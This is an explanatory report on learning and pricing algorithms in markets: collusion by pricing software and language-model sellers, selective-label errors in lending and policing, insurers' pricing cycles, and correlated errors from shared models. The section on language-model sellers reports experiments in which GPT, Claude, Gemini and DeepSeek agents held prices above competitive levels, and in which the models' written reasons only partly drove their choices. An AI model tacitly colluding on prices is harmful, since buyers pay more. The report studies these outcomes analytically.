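*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports substantial evidence that pricing software raises prices in practice. That evidence includes a study by Brown and MacKay (2023), who showed that prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology.

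In the example market from the previous section, each seller's sales equal 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's, and the competitive price is 1.56. Suppose one seller sets its price once a week while the other can respond within the hour. The fast seller's best reply rises by 0.20 for every 1.00 that the slow seller adds to its price. A price increase therefore loses the slow seller fewer customers than it would if the rival's price stayed fixed, so the slow seller's best price is 1.63. The fast seller then charges 1.58. Here the rival really does follow price changes, whereas in the previous section an error in the regression made sellers act as if rivals would.

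Both sellers earn more than the 2.441 per period each would earn at the competitive price. The slow one earns 2.446 and the fast one 2.484. Neither is punishing the other or making a mistake. The slow seller has no reason to buy faster software, because matching its rival's speed would bring back the competitive price and slightly reduce its revenue.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how many times a day a station repriced, how large its price changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins, so they used adoption across each station's brand to isolate the software's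 effect.

In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. A 2020 draft of the study put the rise at 28 percent. If the software had merely estimated demand better or cut costs, a single adopter should have gained too. Unequal speed doesn't explain the pattern well either, since it should have raised margins when just one station became faster, although an effect as small as the one in the example would be hard to detect. The pattern fits two programs that learn to hold prices up together, but it also fits two programs that make matching errors, and the researchers couldn't inspect the software to find out which. Drivers pay the same either way, but matching errors would be more likely to disappear as the software improved.

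### Sellers run by language models

A Q-learning seller needs hundreds of thousands of periods of training, whereas a large language model can start setting prices from a paragraph of instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices for each of two sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each model received the prices of the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. The instructions told it to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or explain how demand worked. The sellers could communicate only through their prices.

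Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the model's instructions in 21 runs each, with 300 periods per run. In the first, they repeated that the model shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. In the second, they noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but were considerably higher with the first, where total profits came close to the joint-monopoly level.

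The models' notes often included warnings about price wars, but a model's stated reasons may not drive its choices. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced one seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had the model set that seller's price again. The notes had a modest effect. In 3,024 such trials, the price rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5 percent of the joint-monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

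The sellers also followed each other's price changes, which Fish and colleagues regard as consistent with reward and punishment. But the measured response looks too weak to deter price cuts. With the instructions that produced the highest prices, a seller lowered its price by about 0.01 after its rival cut by 0.10, and would eventually have lowered it by about 0.02 if the rival's cut had been permanent. If the response to larger cuts were proportional, a seller that cut its price from 1.925 to 1.60 and kept it there would earn about 14 percent more. On these figures, the concern about price wars was exaggerated, and the high prices were a mistake that happened to benefit both sellers. This fits the result when the two sellers had different instructions. The seller whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than the one whose instructions were about profitability.

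The effect persists in more capable models. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, set to reason at length before answering. Prices averaged 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price of 1.92, and the profit gain was about 43 percent.

Lee's own experiment, from October 2026, covers markets with four sellers. It uses the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning at its lowest setting. In each market, all four sellers ran on the same model, two ran on one model and two on another, or each ran on a different one. Lee ran each of the 11 possible line-ups 20 times, for 200 periods each time. The competitive price in this market is 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price is 2.05.

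| Models running the four sellers | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

High prices can hurt sellers as well as customers. In 14 of the 20 runs with GPT sellers, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so high that many customers bought nothing, and on average the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. Their notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. In four of the Gemini runs, all the sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there, and each earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

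The Claude sellers profited from their high prices, but there is little evidence that punishment kept those prices high. After the first 30 periods, sellers run by Claude cut their price in response to a new undercut only 18 percent of the time, and those run by Gemini 22 percent (both figures include mixed markets). A seller that dropped its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the joint-monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per period, but most sellers in these markets never discovered this because they had stopped experimenting.

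Mixing the models did not reliably bring prices down. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together reached a profit gain of 92 percent, more than either model achieved alone. In mixed markets, Gemini opened and settled at the highest prices, but DeepSeek and Claude sellers priced a few cents lower and earned more. A Gemini seller could have taken back some of those customers by matching the lower prices. Because it didn't, it earned less, buyers paid more, and the other sellers could keep their own prices high.

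## Lenders and insurers that learn only from the customers they take on

A lender sees no outcome for the applicants it refuses, whereas a shop that charges too much still sees how much it sells at that price. This gap in the lender's data, known as the selective labels problem, makes some errors last much longer than others.

### Mistakes that stop producing evidence

Suppose a lender refuses any group of applicants whose expected default rate is above 10 percent. If it estimates one group's rate at 8 percent when the true rate is 12, it lends to them, 12 percent default, and the next retraining raises the estimate. If it estimates another group's rate at 12 percent when the true rate is 8, it refuses them, so it gets no repayment data and the estimate stays at 12. The lender therefore discovers only the underestimate, which costs it money.

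Chance alone can produce such errors. Suppose the lender starts with the records of 50 past borrowers from each of 200 groups, half with a true default rate of 8 percent and half with 12. About 21 of the 100 safer groups will show six or more defaults, and the lender will refuse them. About 44 of the riskier groups will show five or fewer, so the lender will accept them. As it lends to those 44 groups, their observed default rates approach 12 percent and it starts refusing them too. The 21 safer groups remain excluded because they get no loans that could correct their records. A few more safe groups join them in later years, when a chance run of defaults pushes them over the cut-off.

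Eventually, the lender's only remaining mistakes are refusals, which don't appear in its records as mistakes because it never made the loans. Its predictions are accurate for every group it still lends to.

A model that scores individuals can do somewhat better than this because it uses data about similar people. If accepted applicants who resemble a refused one repay their loans, the refused applicant's estimate improves too. Lenders have long tried to go further with reject inference, which means guessing how refused applicants would have behaved and adding the guesses to the training data.

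### What guessing can repair

To test the guesses, researchers need to know what refused applicants would have done. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data of this kind from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain. Besides 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 refused ones, the data included 1,967 applications that Monedo had approved at random. A loan counted as bad if the borrower was behind on payments for at least three months in a row.

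Of the loans Monedo had approved in the normal way, 39 percent were bad, compared with 66 percent of the random ones. Monedo had historically accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants. If these rates held throughout, roughly 73 to 84 percent of the people it refused would have been bad borrowers, and 16 to 27 percent would have repaid.

The missing outcomes distort both the model and the lender's assessment of it. In a simulation, Kozodoi and colleagues had a lender repeatedly retrain its model on the applicants it had accepted. Tests on accepted loans suggested that 1.4 percent of the borrowers the model chose would default, but the true figure among new applicants was about 21 percent. The tests underestimated defaults because they included only people an earlier version of the model had accepted, whereas new applicants include many people unlike any the lender has accepted.

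Their remedy is to include the refused applicants in the test. The computer draws a random outcome for each one, using the applicant's old score as the probability of default, and then measures the model's performance on the whole group. It repeats both steps many times and averages the results. On the Monedo data, this cut the typical error in the predicted bad rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

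Improving the model itself was harder. The table shows how some of the methods that Kozodoi and colleagues compared performed on the randomly approved loans. Ranking accuracy runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. The bad rate is for a lender that accepts the safest-looking 20 to 40 percent of applicants.

| Treatment of refused applicants in training | Ranking accuracy | Bad rate among those accepted |
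|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Count them all as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Fill in outcomes from credit-bureau scores | 0.798 | 25.1% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the whole population | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Label only selected refused applicants | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The last row shows the paper's own method. It discards the refused applicants who differ most from accepted ones, because any guess about them would be unreliable. It also discards those who differ least, because they would add little. A simple model then labels some of the rest, but only where its prediction is very high or very low, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The process stops when the corrected test shows no further improvement.

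Only four of the nine methods tested did better overall than ignoring refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that their method could raise profit by up to 2.1 cents per dollar lent, and that using the corrected test to choose an acceptance rate could raise it by up to 5.7 cents. They calculated these gains from assumed loan terms, not from profits that Monedo earned. The paper also gives the second gain as $29.27 on an average loan of $375, but that would be 7.8 cents per dollar, which exceeds the paper's own maximum. Monedo's applicants were unusually risky, so a bank with mostly reliable customers might see different gains.

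Reject inference works best when the recorded features explain whom the lender refused. If a lender turns away everyone below a certain income, and defaults fall steadily as income rises among the people it accepts, it can extend that trend to lower incomes and may be roughly right. Reject inference is less reliable when staff overrule the model for reasons that aren't in the data, such as a court judgment against the applicant, because refused people are then riskier than accepted people with the same score. The Heckman model, which economists developed for this kind of problem, estimates the lender's decision and the borrower's repayment together. In the simulations, it beat the paper's own method only when staff overruled more than about a fifth of decisions, and it did very badly when they overruled few.

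None of this corrects the estimate for the group whose true default rate is 8 percent. Suppose the lender adds 1,000 refused members of the group to its data and fills in their outcomes at the estimated rate of 12 percent. The refitted model will estimate 12 percent again, now from what looks like a large sample. Only real outcomes can show the mistake. The lender can get some by approving a few applicants at random, as Monedo did, or another lender can get them by lending to the group.

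### A learner that counts its own discoveries

The lender's error stays at four percentage points, but in some systems the same lack of outside evidence makes an error grow. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved this for a simplified version of the software that some US police forces were using to decide where to patrol.

In one model of policing, an officer decides which of two areas to patrol each day by drawing a ball from an urn, where each area has its own colour. The officer puts the ball back and, if the patrol finds a crime, adds another ball of that colour. When crime is equally common in both areas and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of patrols in the first area is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. When the officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in the first area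 and an 11 percent chance in the second, the second area's share eventually approaches 100 percent.

With these numbers, the shift would take a very long time, because the number of crimes recorded in the first area would have to grow about ten-billion-fold for the odds to move tenfold towards the second. In practice, early luck would make the patrols lopsided long before the one-point difference did.

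The police system goes wrong because it counts the crimes found in an area without dividing by the number of visits. A lender knows how many loans it has made, so it doesn't confuse more lending with more repayment. Ensign and colleagues showed that outside evidence, in the form of crimes reported by residents, reduces the police system's runaway effect without removing it. If reports and discoveries have equal weight in the 10 and 11 percent example, their formula gives the first area 46.4 percent of patrols, close to its 47.6 percent share of crime.

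### When another lender takes on the refused customers

A rival's experience is the closest thing a lender has to a resident's report. Suppose a rival estimates the 8 percent group correctly, lends to it, and reports the repayments to a credit bureau, which keeps files on borrowers for all lenders to consult. When some members of the group later apply to the first lender again, it can see those repayments in their files. This helps only the people the rival lent to. To correct its estimate for the whole group, the first lender would have to look up what happened to the applicants it had refused.

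In Rwanda, a government programme set up a savings and credit co-operative in each of the country's 416 municipalities, more than half of which had no formal lender before. The co-operatives began lending in late 2011 and reported their loans to a bureau open to all lenders. *Serving the Underserved* (Agarwal, Kigabo and colleagues, 2021) used records of every formal loan to individuals from 2008 to 2016 and found that 8 percent of the people who took their first loan from a co-operative later borrowed from a bank. These borrowers were no riskier than the banks' existing borrowers, and the banks gave them lower interest rates and longer loans than they gave first-time customers with no credit history.

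The banks evidently found the co-operatives' records useful. But few banks had been present to refuse these people earlier, so the study shows lenders filling a gap in their knowledge more than reversing a mistake. The banks also picked the safer borrowers and left the co-operatives with riskier ones. A lender has less reason to keep paying to learn who repays if its rivals then take its best customers.

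The first lender can also be automated. Prosper is a US website that scores and prices personal loans by algorithm and lets investors fund them. Balyuk (2019), in *Financial Innovation and Borrowers*, compared people who had applied there more than once. After someone obtained a Prosper loan, banks raised that person's limits on credit cards and similar accounts by $1,020 on average, or 2.6 percent, and delinquencies did not rise. The increase in limits was 5.2 percent for people with shorter credit histories and lower scores.

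People who obtain loans may differ from those who don't, so Balyuk also compared applicants just above and just below Prosper's funding threshold, who were otherwise much alike. A loan could go ahead only if investors committed at least 70 percent of the amount requested. This comparison also suggested that banks raised credit limits for people who obtained loans. It helps to rule out the explanation that borrowers looked safer to banks because they had paid down their credit cards, as most did with the money. Those just above the threshold did not reduce their card balances, and banks raised their limits anyway. The published version, *FinTech Lending and Bank Credit Access for Consumers*, reports a stronger effect where the banks' information differed more from Prosper's, as one would expect if the banks were learning from Prosper.

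*The Role of FinTech in Small Business Lending*, by Beaumont, Tang and Vansteenberghe, gives a different explanation for a similar pattern among French firms. After a firm borrowed from an online platform, its bank credit rose by 20 percent in the long term, but only if it had invested in new assets. Firms that had done so were then more likely to pledge collateral to banks. The banks may therefore have lent more because they had security for their loans, without learning anything new about the firms. This explanation fits Balyuk's borrowers poorly, because people don't usually pledge collateral for a credit card.

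On Balyuk's reading, banks take the approval itself as a good sign, whether or not they have seen the borrower repay. A mistaken approval would then mislead them too. (In the Monedo test, outcomes filled in from bureau scores made the model slightly worse. A bureau score is itself a prediction, whereas a repayment is an outcome.)

### When a refusal or a bad rating spreads

In Italy, a bank considering a new applicant can see in the national credit register whether other banks have refused that firm in the past six months. Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene used this time limit to separate the effect of seeing a refusal from the effect of whatever caused it in *Information externalities in the credit market and the spell of credit rationing* (2017). They found that past refusals made banks less likely to approve a loan and firms more likely to stop looking for one.

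Their earlier draft, *Sharing information on lending decisions* (2014), also found that refusals led firms to give up. But among firms that kept applying, it found that those with past refusals were on average more likely to get a loan, unless banks found them hard to assess. The draft explains that applying again takes effort, so a firm that persists shows confidence in its project. The effect of refusals on firms' searches is therefore better established than their effect on banks' decisions.

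Being able to apply to several lenders protects applicants from one lender's mistake, but much of that protection can be lost if lenders are even moderately influenced by each other's refusals. Suppose each of three lenders would wrongly refuse a sound applicant one time in five. If they decide independently, all three refuse 0.8 percent of sound applicants. If a lender that sees a refusal on file refuses half the time, the figure is 5 percent. (If all three used the same model, it could be as high as 20 percent, which the next section discusses.) No lender can discover the mistake, because these applicants never get a loan that they could repay.

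A study from Peru shows that a bad credit rating can affect a borrower even when it contains no information. Banks there rate each borrower from 0 (normal) to 4 (loss) in a shared register. When a bank that holds at least 20 percent of a borrower's debt gives a worse rating than the other banks, they must match it. Garmaise and Natividad (2017) noticed in *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints* that exchange rates could trigger this rule. Suppose 19 percent of someone's debt is a badly rated dollar loan and the rest is a well rated loan in Peruvian soles from another bank. If the dollar rises enough, the dollar loan reaches 20 percent of the debt, and the other bank has to downgrade the borrower even though the borrower's behaviour has not changed.

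Garmaise and Natividad compared borrowers just above and below the cutoff. The effect on ratings was clear for only about five months. Borrowing was unchanged after one year, but more than 30 percent lower after two and more than 35 percent lower after three. By then the affected borrowers were also 3.7 percentage points more likely to have left the consumer loan market, compared with an average of 15 percent. The banks had all the data they needed to see that the downgrade was accidental, but apparently they either didn't check or didn't think it mattered.

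The effect is surprisingly large, since the average rating worsened by less than a tenth of a class. Peruvian banks must set aside more money against badly rated loans, but that cost had gone by the time lending fell, so the mark left in the borrower's history is a likelier cause. The error may also have partly come true. Borrowers were more likely to pay off their most troubled loans in the year after the downgrade, but by the third year they were 2.7 percentage points more likely to have a loan in court collection, a result of only borderline statistical significance.

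The high-cost British loans described in the first section also damaged borrowers' standing with banks, an effect that Liberman and colleagues call a "self-reinforcing stigma". So a new loan in a credit file can count for or against the borrower, depending on who made it.

Hiding refusals from other lenders may lead banks to tighten their standards for everybody, because each bank knows that some of its applicants have failed other banks' checks but can't tell which ones. The bank that accepts an applicant may be the one that overlooked a problem, a risk economists call the winner's curse.

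### The cheapest insurer is usually too optimistic

Suppose five insurers estimate the cost of insuring a customer whose true expected cost is 500. Their estimates are independent, right on average and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 50. The lowest of the five averages about 442. If each insurer adds a 10 percent margin, the cheapest quote averages 486, and the insurer that wins the customer can expect to lose 14. With ten insurers, the lowest estimate averages about 423.

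Insurers that charge too little learn from their losses. Suppose five insurers make typical estimates of 442, 475, 500, 525 and 558, and each charges exactly its estimate. The first insurer wins the customers, pays out 500 for each and raises its estimate to 500. The insurer at 475 is now the cheapest, and it soon raises its estimate to 500 too. The lowest price in the market is then 500, which is correct. The insurers at 525 and 558 never win a customer, so they never learn that their estimates are too high. Their errors persist for the same reason as a lender's mistaken refusals, but they do less harm because customers can buy elsewhere.

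With real claims, the gap keeps reopening because the insurer whose customers happened to have few accidents last year will have the lowest estimate this year. If retraining reduces the standard deviation of the estimates from 50 to 10, the lowest of five will still be about 12 too low. An insurer can allow for this in advance by adding a margin based on the number of rivals and the typical error. In the original example, the margin would be 58 with five insurers and 77 with ten.

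An insurer needs to know a good deal about its rivals to set such a margin, and automated markets don't necessarily provide that information. *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via Reinforcement Learning* (Treetanthiploet, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the British market, where customers may accept fewer than 2 percent of even a successful insurer's quotes. An insurer that quotes to 10,000 people might therefore see the claims of only 200. It learns its rivals' prices only weeks later and in summary form, by which time the rivals may have changed them several times.

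Treetanthiploet and colleagues built software that learns which price to quote each customer. It weighs the chance that the customer accepts against the first-year profit if they do, but it calculates that profit from the insurer's own estimate of the cost. If the estimate is 442 and the true cost is 500, a quote of 480 appears to earn 38 but actually loses 20, and it is low enough to attract the customer. Software that is better at finding customers who look profitable will also be better at finding those whose costs the insurer has underestimated, so such software depends heavily on somebody correcting the cost model with actual claims.

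### Late claims and a six-year swing

Claims take time to arrive, and some injury claims take years to settle, so an insurer may be correcting a price that it has already changed. Profits in US property and liability insurance have swung between high and low six or seven times since 1950, each swing lasting six to seven years on average. In 1985, Emilio Venezian proposed that insurers' pricing methods produce this pattern, which insurers call the underwriting cycle. As the Italian insurer Generali summarises his idea, insurers base premiums on the claims they expect and then adjust for past forecasting errors.

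A model simpler than Venezian's shows how a delay can turn this adjustment into a cycle. Suppose the true cost is always 500 and the insurer has charged 442 for two years. Each year it changes its current premium by the full shortfall in the latest complete claims, which belong to the year before the current one. The rule is

next premium = current premium + (500 − last year's premium).

The premium then goes 442, 442, 500, 558, 558, 500, and repeats this cycle every six years. In the third year it is exactly right, but the next claims to arrive still reflect the old premium of 442, so the insurer adds another 58.

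The swings depend on how much of each shortfall the insurer passes on. If it passes on half, each cycle lasts eight years and the swings shrink by about 30 percent a year. If it passes on 120 percent, perhaps to recover earlier losses, the swings grow by about 10 percent a year. Without the delay, passing on the full shortfall would correct the premium in one step.

Repricing more often doesn't shorten the delay and can make the swings worse. If an insurer adjusts its premium every month using claims that are a year behind, the swings grow once it passes on more than about 13 percent of each shortfall per adjustment. Software that raises prices whenever the latest claims exceed a target could easily do this. Software that instead estimates the cost from the claims and sets the premium to that estimate would move the premium from 442 to 500 and keep it there, as long as the underlying cost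 was steady.

### Insurers' capital as a rival explanation

The other main account attributes the cycle to changes in insurers' capital, which can produce it even without forecasting errors. Insurers hold capital to pay unexpectedly large claims. A disaster depletes it, and raising more is expensive, so insurers offer less cover and prices rise. The higher prices rebuild their capital, they compete for customers again, and prices fall.

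*Robust Investment-Driven Insurance Pricing and Liquidity Management* (Chen, Dhaene and colleagues, 2026) models a competitive insurance market in which the industry's total reserves move between two limits. Insurers raise new capital at the lower limit and pay dividends at the upper one. Prices are high near the lower limit and low near the upper one. When reserves are high, insurers may even knowingly charge less than the expected claims, provided their investments tend to do well when claims are heavy. An insurer that loses money on its policies therefore hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and retraining on those losses could "correct" a price that was deliberate.

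The main evidence for the delay account is statistical. The pricing rule above implies that each year's profit depends in a particular way on the profits of the previous two years. *Underwriting Apophenia and Cryptids* (2013) traces the belief in cycles to a 1982 paper that found such a pattern, and later studies reported it in many rich countries. But insurers that forecast sensibly could also produce the pattern if their data arrive a year late and their accounts for one calendar year mix policies priced in two years. The pattern is therefore consistent with a delay, but it doesn't show that insurers overreact to old claims.

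Shifts in the supply of insurance explain the cycle well over one 42-year period, which favours the capital account. The sudden price rises in US liability insurance in 1985 and 1986 also favour it, because they seem too large for delays in data and accounting to have caused. If capital drives prices, a costly hurricane should raise them even for kinds of insurance where forecasts were accurate, whereas if delayed corrections drive them, prices should rise mainly where past premiums were too low.

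There may be no regular cycle to explain. *Underwriting Apophenia and Cryptids* asks whether it is a statistical illusion, and six or seven swings are few enough that they could well be due to chance. Some tests have found no evidence that past results predict annual US underwriting performance. Venezian himself later criticised studies of the cycle for leaving out relevant variables and using unsuitable data and risky statistical methods.

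There is little research on competing automated insurers that learn from their own claims. In the market simulated by Treetanthiploet and colleagues, only their own software learns. It outperformed most of the alternatives they tested, but its rivals' prices came from a fixed dataset and did not respond to its quotes. Chen and colleagues model many competing insurers, but none of them learns from claims. Neither model can therefore show whether frequent retraining by every insurer would reduce or increase price swings.

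## Why errors stop cancelling when systems share models and suppliers

An applicant whom one lender wrongly refuses can try another, and a home-price estimate drawn from 25 sales is less noisy than one drawn from a single sale. Both safeguards rely on different systems, or different sales, having different errors. If n estimates each have an error variance of s², and every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance of their average is

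s² (1 + (n − 1) r) / n.

If ten systems each have error variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation r, the variance of their average error is 0.10 s² when r is 0 and 0.55 s² when r is 0.5. Averaging ten systems with a correlation of 0.5 is therefore slightly worse than averaging two independent ones, which gives a variance of 0.50 s². Adding more correlated systems barely helps, because the variance never falls below r s².

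Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good applicants. All five will refuse the same good applicant in 1 case in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but in 1 case in 10 if their errors are identical. Each lender's own error rate is 10 percent either way, so no lender could tell from its own records whether its errors matched the others'. Independent errors also let more bad applicants get loans. If each lender wrongly accepts 10 percent of bad applicants, 41 percent of bad applicants can get a loan from at least one lender when errors are independent, compared with 10 percent when errors are identical.

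### People whom every system fails

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial systems, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, on each of eleven datasets of speech, faces or text. On every dataset, all three systems failed on the same case more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table shows four of the datasets.

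| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| Facial expressions (RAFDB) | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Sentiment of reviews (WAIMAI) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Some cases may be hard for any system, though Toups and colleagues had no trouble labelling the faces that all three systems got wrong. They also found that when one system improved between 2020 and 2022, only about 10 percent of its newly correct answers were on cases that both of the others got wrong, although such cases made up 27 percent of those it could have fixed. Most of the improvements therefore helped people for whom at least one other system already worked.

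*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect in about 4 million real job applications that one supplier, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers. Applicants play online games, and a model compares their play with that of current employees. The 1,746 positions shared 555 models. Of the people who applied to four positions, the software recommended rejecting 10 percent from all four. If the decisions had been independent, at the average rejection rate of 41.8 percent, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Of those who applied to ten, it recommended rejecting 4 percent from all ten, compared with about 0.02 percent if the decisions had been independent.

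Few of these people had applied to two employers that used exactly the same model. More often, different models used the same inputs, because pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days. One bad session can therefore count against an applicant at every employer that reuses those results.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. The share of applicants rejected by every firm they applied to matched what independent decisions would produce. This supports the idea that the shared supplier matters, but the applicants weren't comparable. The researchers designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, so employers who judged them correctly would tend to reject the same people even without a shared supplier.

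When pymetrics ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But people apply for only some positions. If they applied to a plausible range of them, they would need 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

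Buying from different suppliers helps less if their models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

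Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even across different companies and designs. Part of the link with accuracy may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are closer to being right and better models may choose those. The study's models date from early 2025 or before. If the link has held, today's more accurate models agree on their errors more often than those did.

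Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs, and compared some of the ratings with ones they made themselves. The models' errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that level, averaging ten models removes only about 31 percent of the error variance. The true correlation is probably lower, because an odd human rating makes every model appear wrong at once.

In a simulation with these ratings, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had chosen independently at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent had none, although some of them may have been unsuitable. If all the firms had used the same model, 75 percent would have had none.

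### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Firms may adopt a shared system because it is more accurate and still get worse results. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, where "monoculture" means many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own staff or with an algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

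Suppose three candidates are worth 300, 200 and 100 to either firm. In one of the paper's ranking models, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor below 1. Let that factor be 0.5 for each firm's staff and 0.46 for the algorithm. The algorithm then puts the best candidate first 59.8 percent of the time, and each firm's staff 57.1 percent. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

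| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 224.1 | 222.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 227.7 | 223.6 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 223.6, less than the 224.1 it would get from its own less accurate ranking. The loss comes from the second hire. If both firms use the algorithm and it ranks the best candidate last, neither hires that person. With separate rankings, the second firm may notice someone the first missed. The best candidate goes without a job 12.7 percent of the time when the firms share the algorithm, and 11.6 percent when they don't.

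The theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the first firm ranks less accurately. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, a somewhat more accurate algorithm can produce the trap. A much more accurate algorithm doesn't, because its gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of a second, independent ranking.

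The harm in the examples is usually small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one where total value falls by about 4 percent, and another with three firms where value per firm falls from 0.552 to 0.551. In some ranking models sharing makes no difference, and in a few cases it helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture in that market doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But a small average loss can still fall heavily on the people every firm rejects.

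### One pricing model for competing sellers

In pricing, the main danger of a shared model is that sellers stop undercutting each other. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses two sellers who follow the same language model's recommendations. With illustrative numbers in the paper's profit table, each seller earns 3 if both charge a high price and 2 if both charge a low one. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other 1.5. Each seller would therefore earn more by charging the low price, whatever the other did.

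The provider periodically retrains the model on both sellers' results, making high recommendations more common if they have earned more than low ones. If the two sellers always get the same recommendation, retraining compares only the profit of 3 when both charge the high price with the profit of 2 when both charge the low one. It therefore favours the high price, the same mistake that sellers without a shared model make when their price experiments coincide. If the recommendations are independent and each price is equally common, a high price earns 2.25 on average and a low one 2.75, so retraining favours the low price. With these profits, retraining favours the high price once the correlation between the two sellers' prices exceeds one third.

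Cao and Hu's result depends on "output fidelity", the probability that a recommendation matches the model's internal preference. Prices always end up competitive when fidelity is below a critical level, but above it they can end up either competitive or high, depending on the model's initial preference. Firms tend to choose settings that make the output consistent, which raises fidelity. Retraining rarely, on large batches of data, also makes it less likely that a chance run of low prices will move the model out of the high-price region. In the revised version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu add that using several providers, adding random variation or following the advice less closely all push prices towards the competitive level.

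The theory covers only two sellers and two prices, and it assumes that the provider retrains on their profits. Its advice to diversify also has only partial support from experiments. In the four-seller markets described earlier, Lee found that only markets with a different language model for every seller were significantly less collusive than the average market with a single model. In *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025) model firms that set a price for each customer, and similarly find that consumers are worse off when the firms' predictions are more correlated.

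### RealPage and the landlords

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. From late 2022, renters sued it and about 50 of the largest US apartment owners and operators, alleging that the software let landlords collude to raise rents. The US Justice Department sued in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage non-public data on their rents and leases, and that the software pooled this data to recommend rents to each of them. A landlord that follows a recommendation has less reason to fear losing tenants if its neighbours are receiving similar recommendations.

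A common supplier can also amplify an ordinary error. Suppose a program estimates the market rent from comparable flats and always adds $10 too much. If a tenth of those flats follow its recommendations, a tenth of the error comes back as market data, and the recommended rent settles about $11 too high. If 80 percent follow them, it settles $50 too high. In this simple case, which doesn't describe RealPage's software, the loop gain equals the supplier's market share.

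A federal court in Tennessee has approved the settlements, ending the renters' case, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the fund is $359,925,000, and the settling defendants deny wrongdoing but agreed to change their practices. The court did not decide who was right, so the case hasn't established whether the software raised rents.

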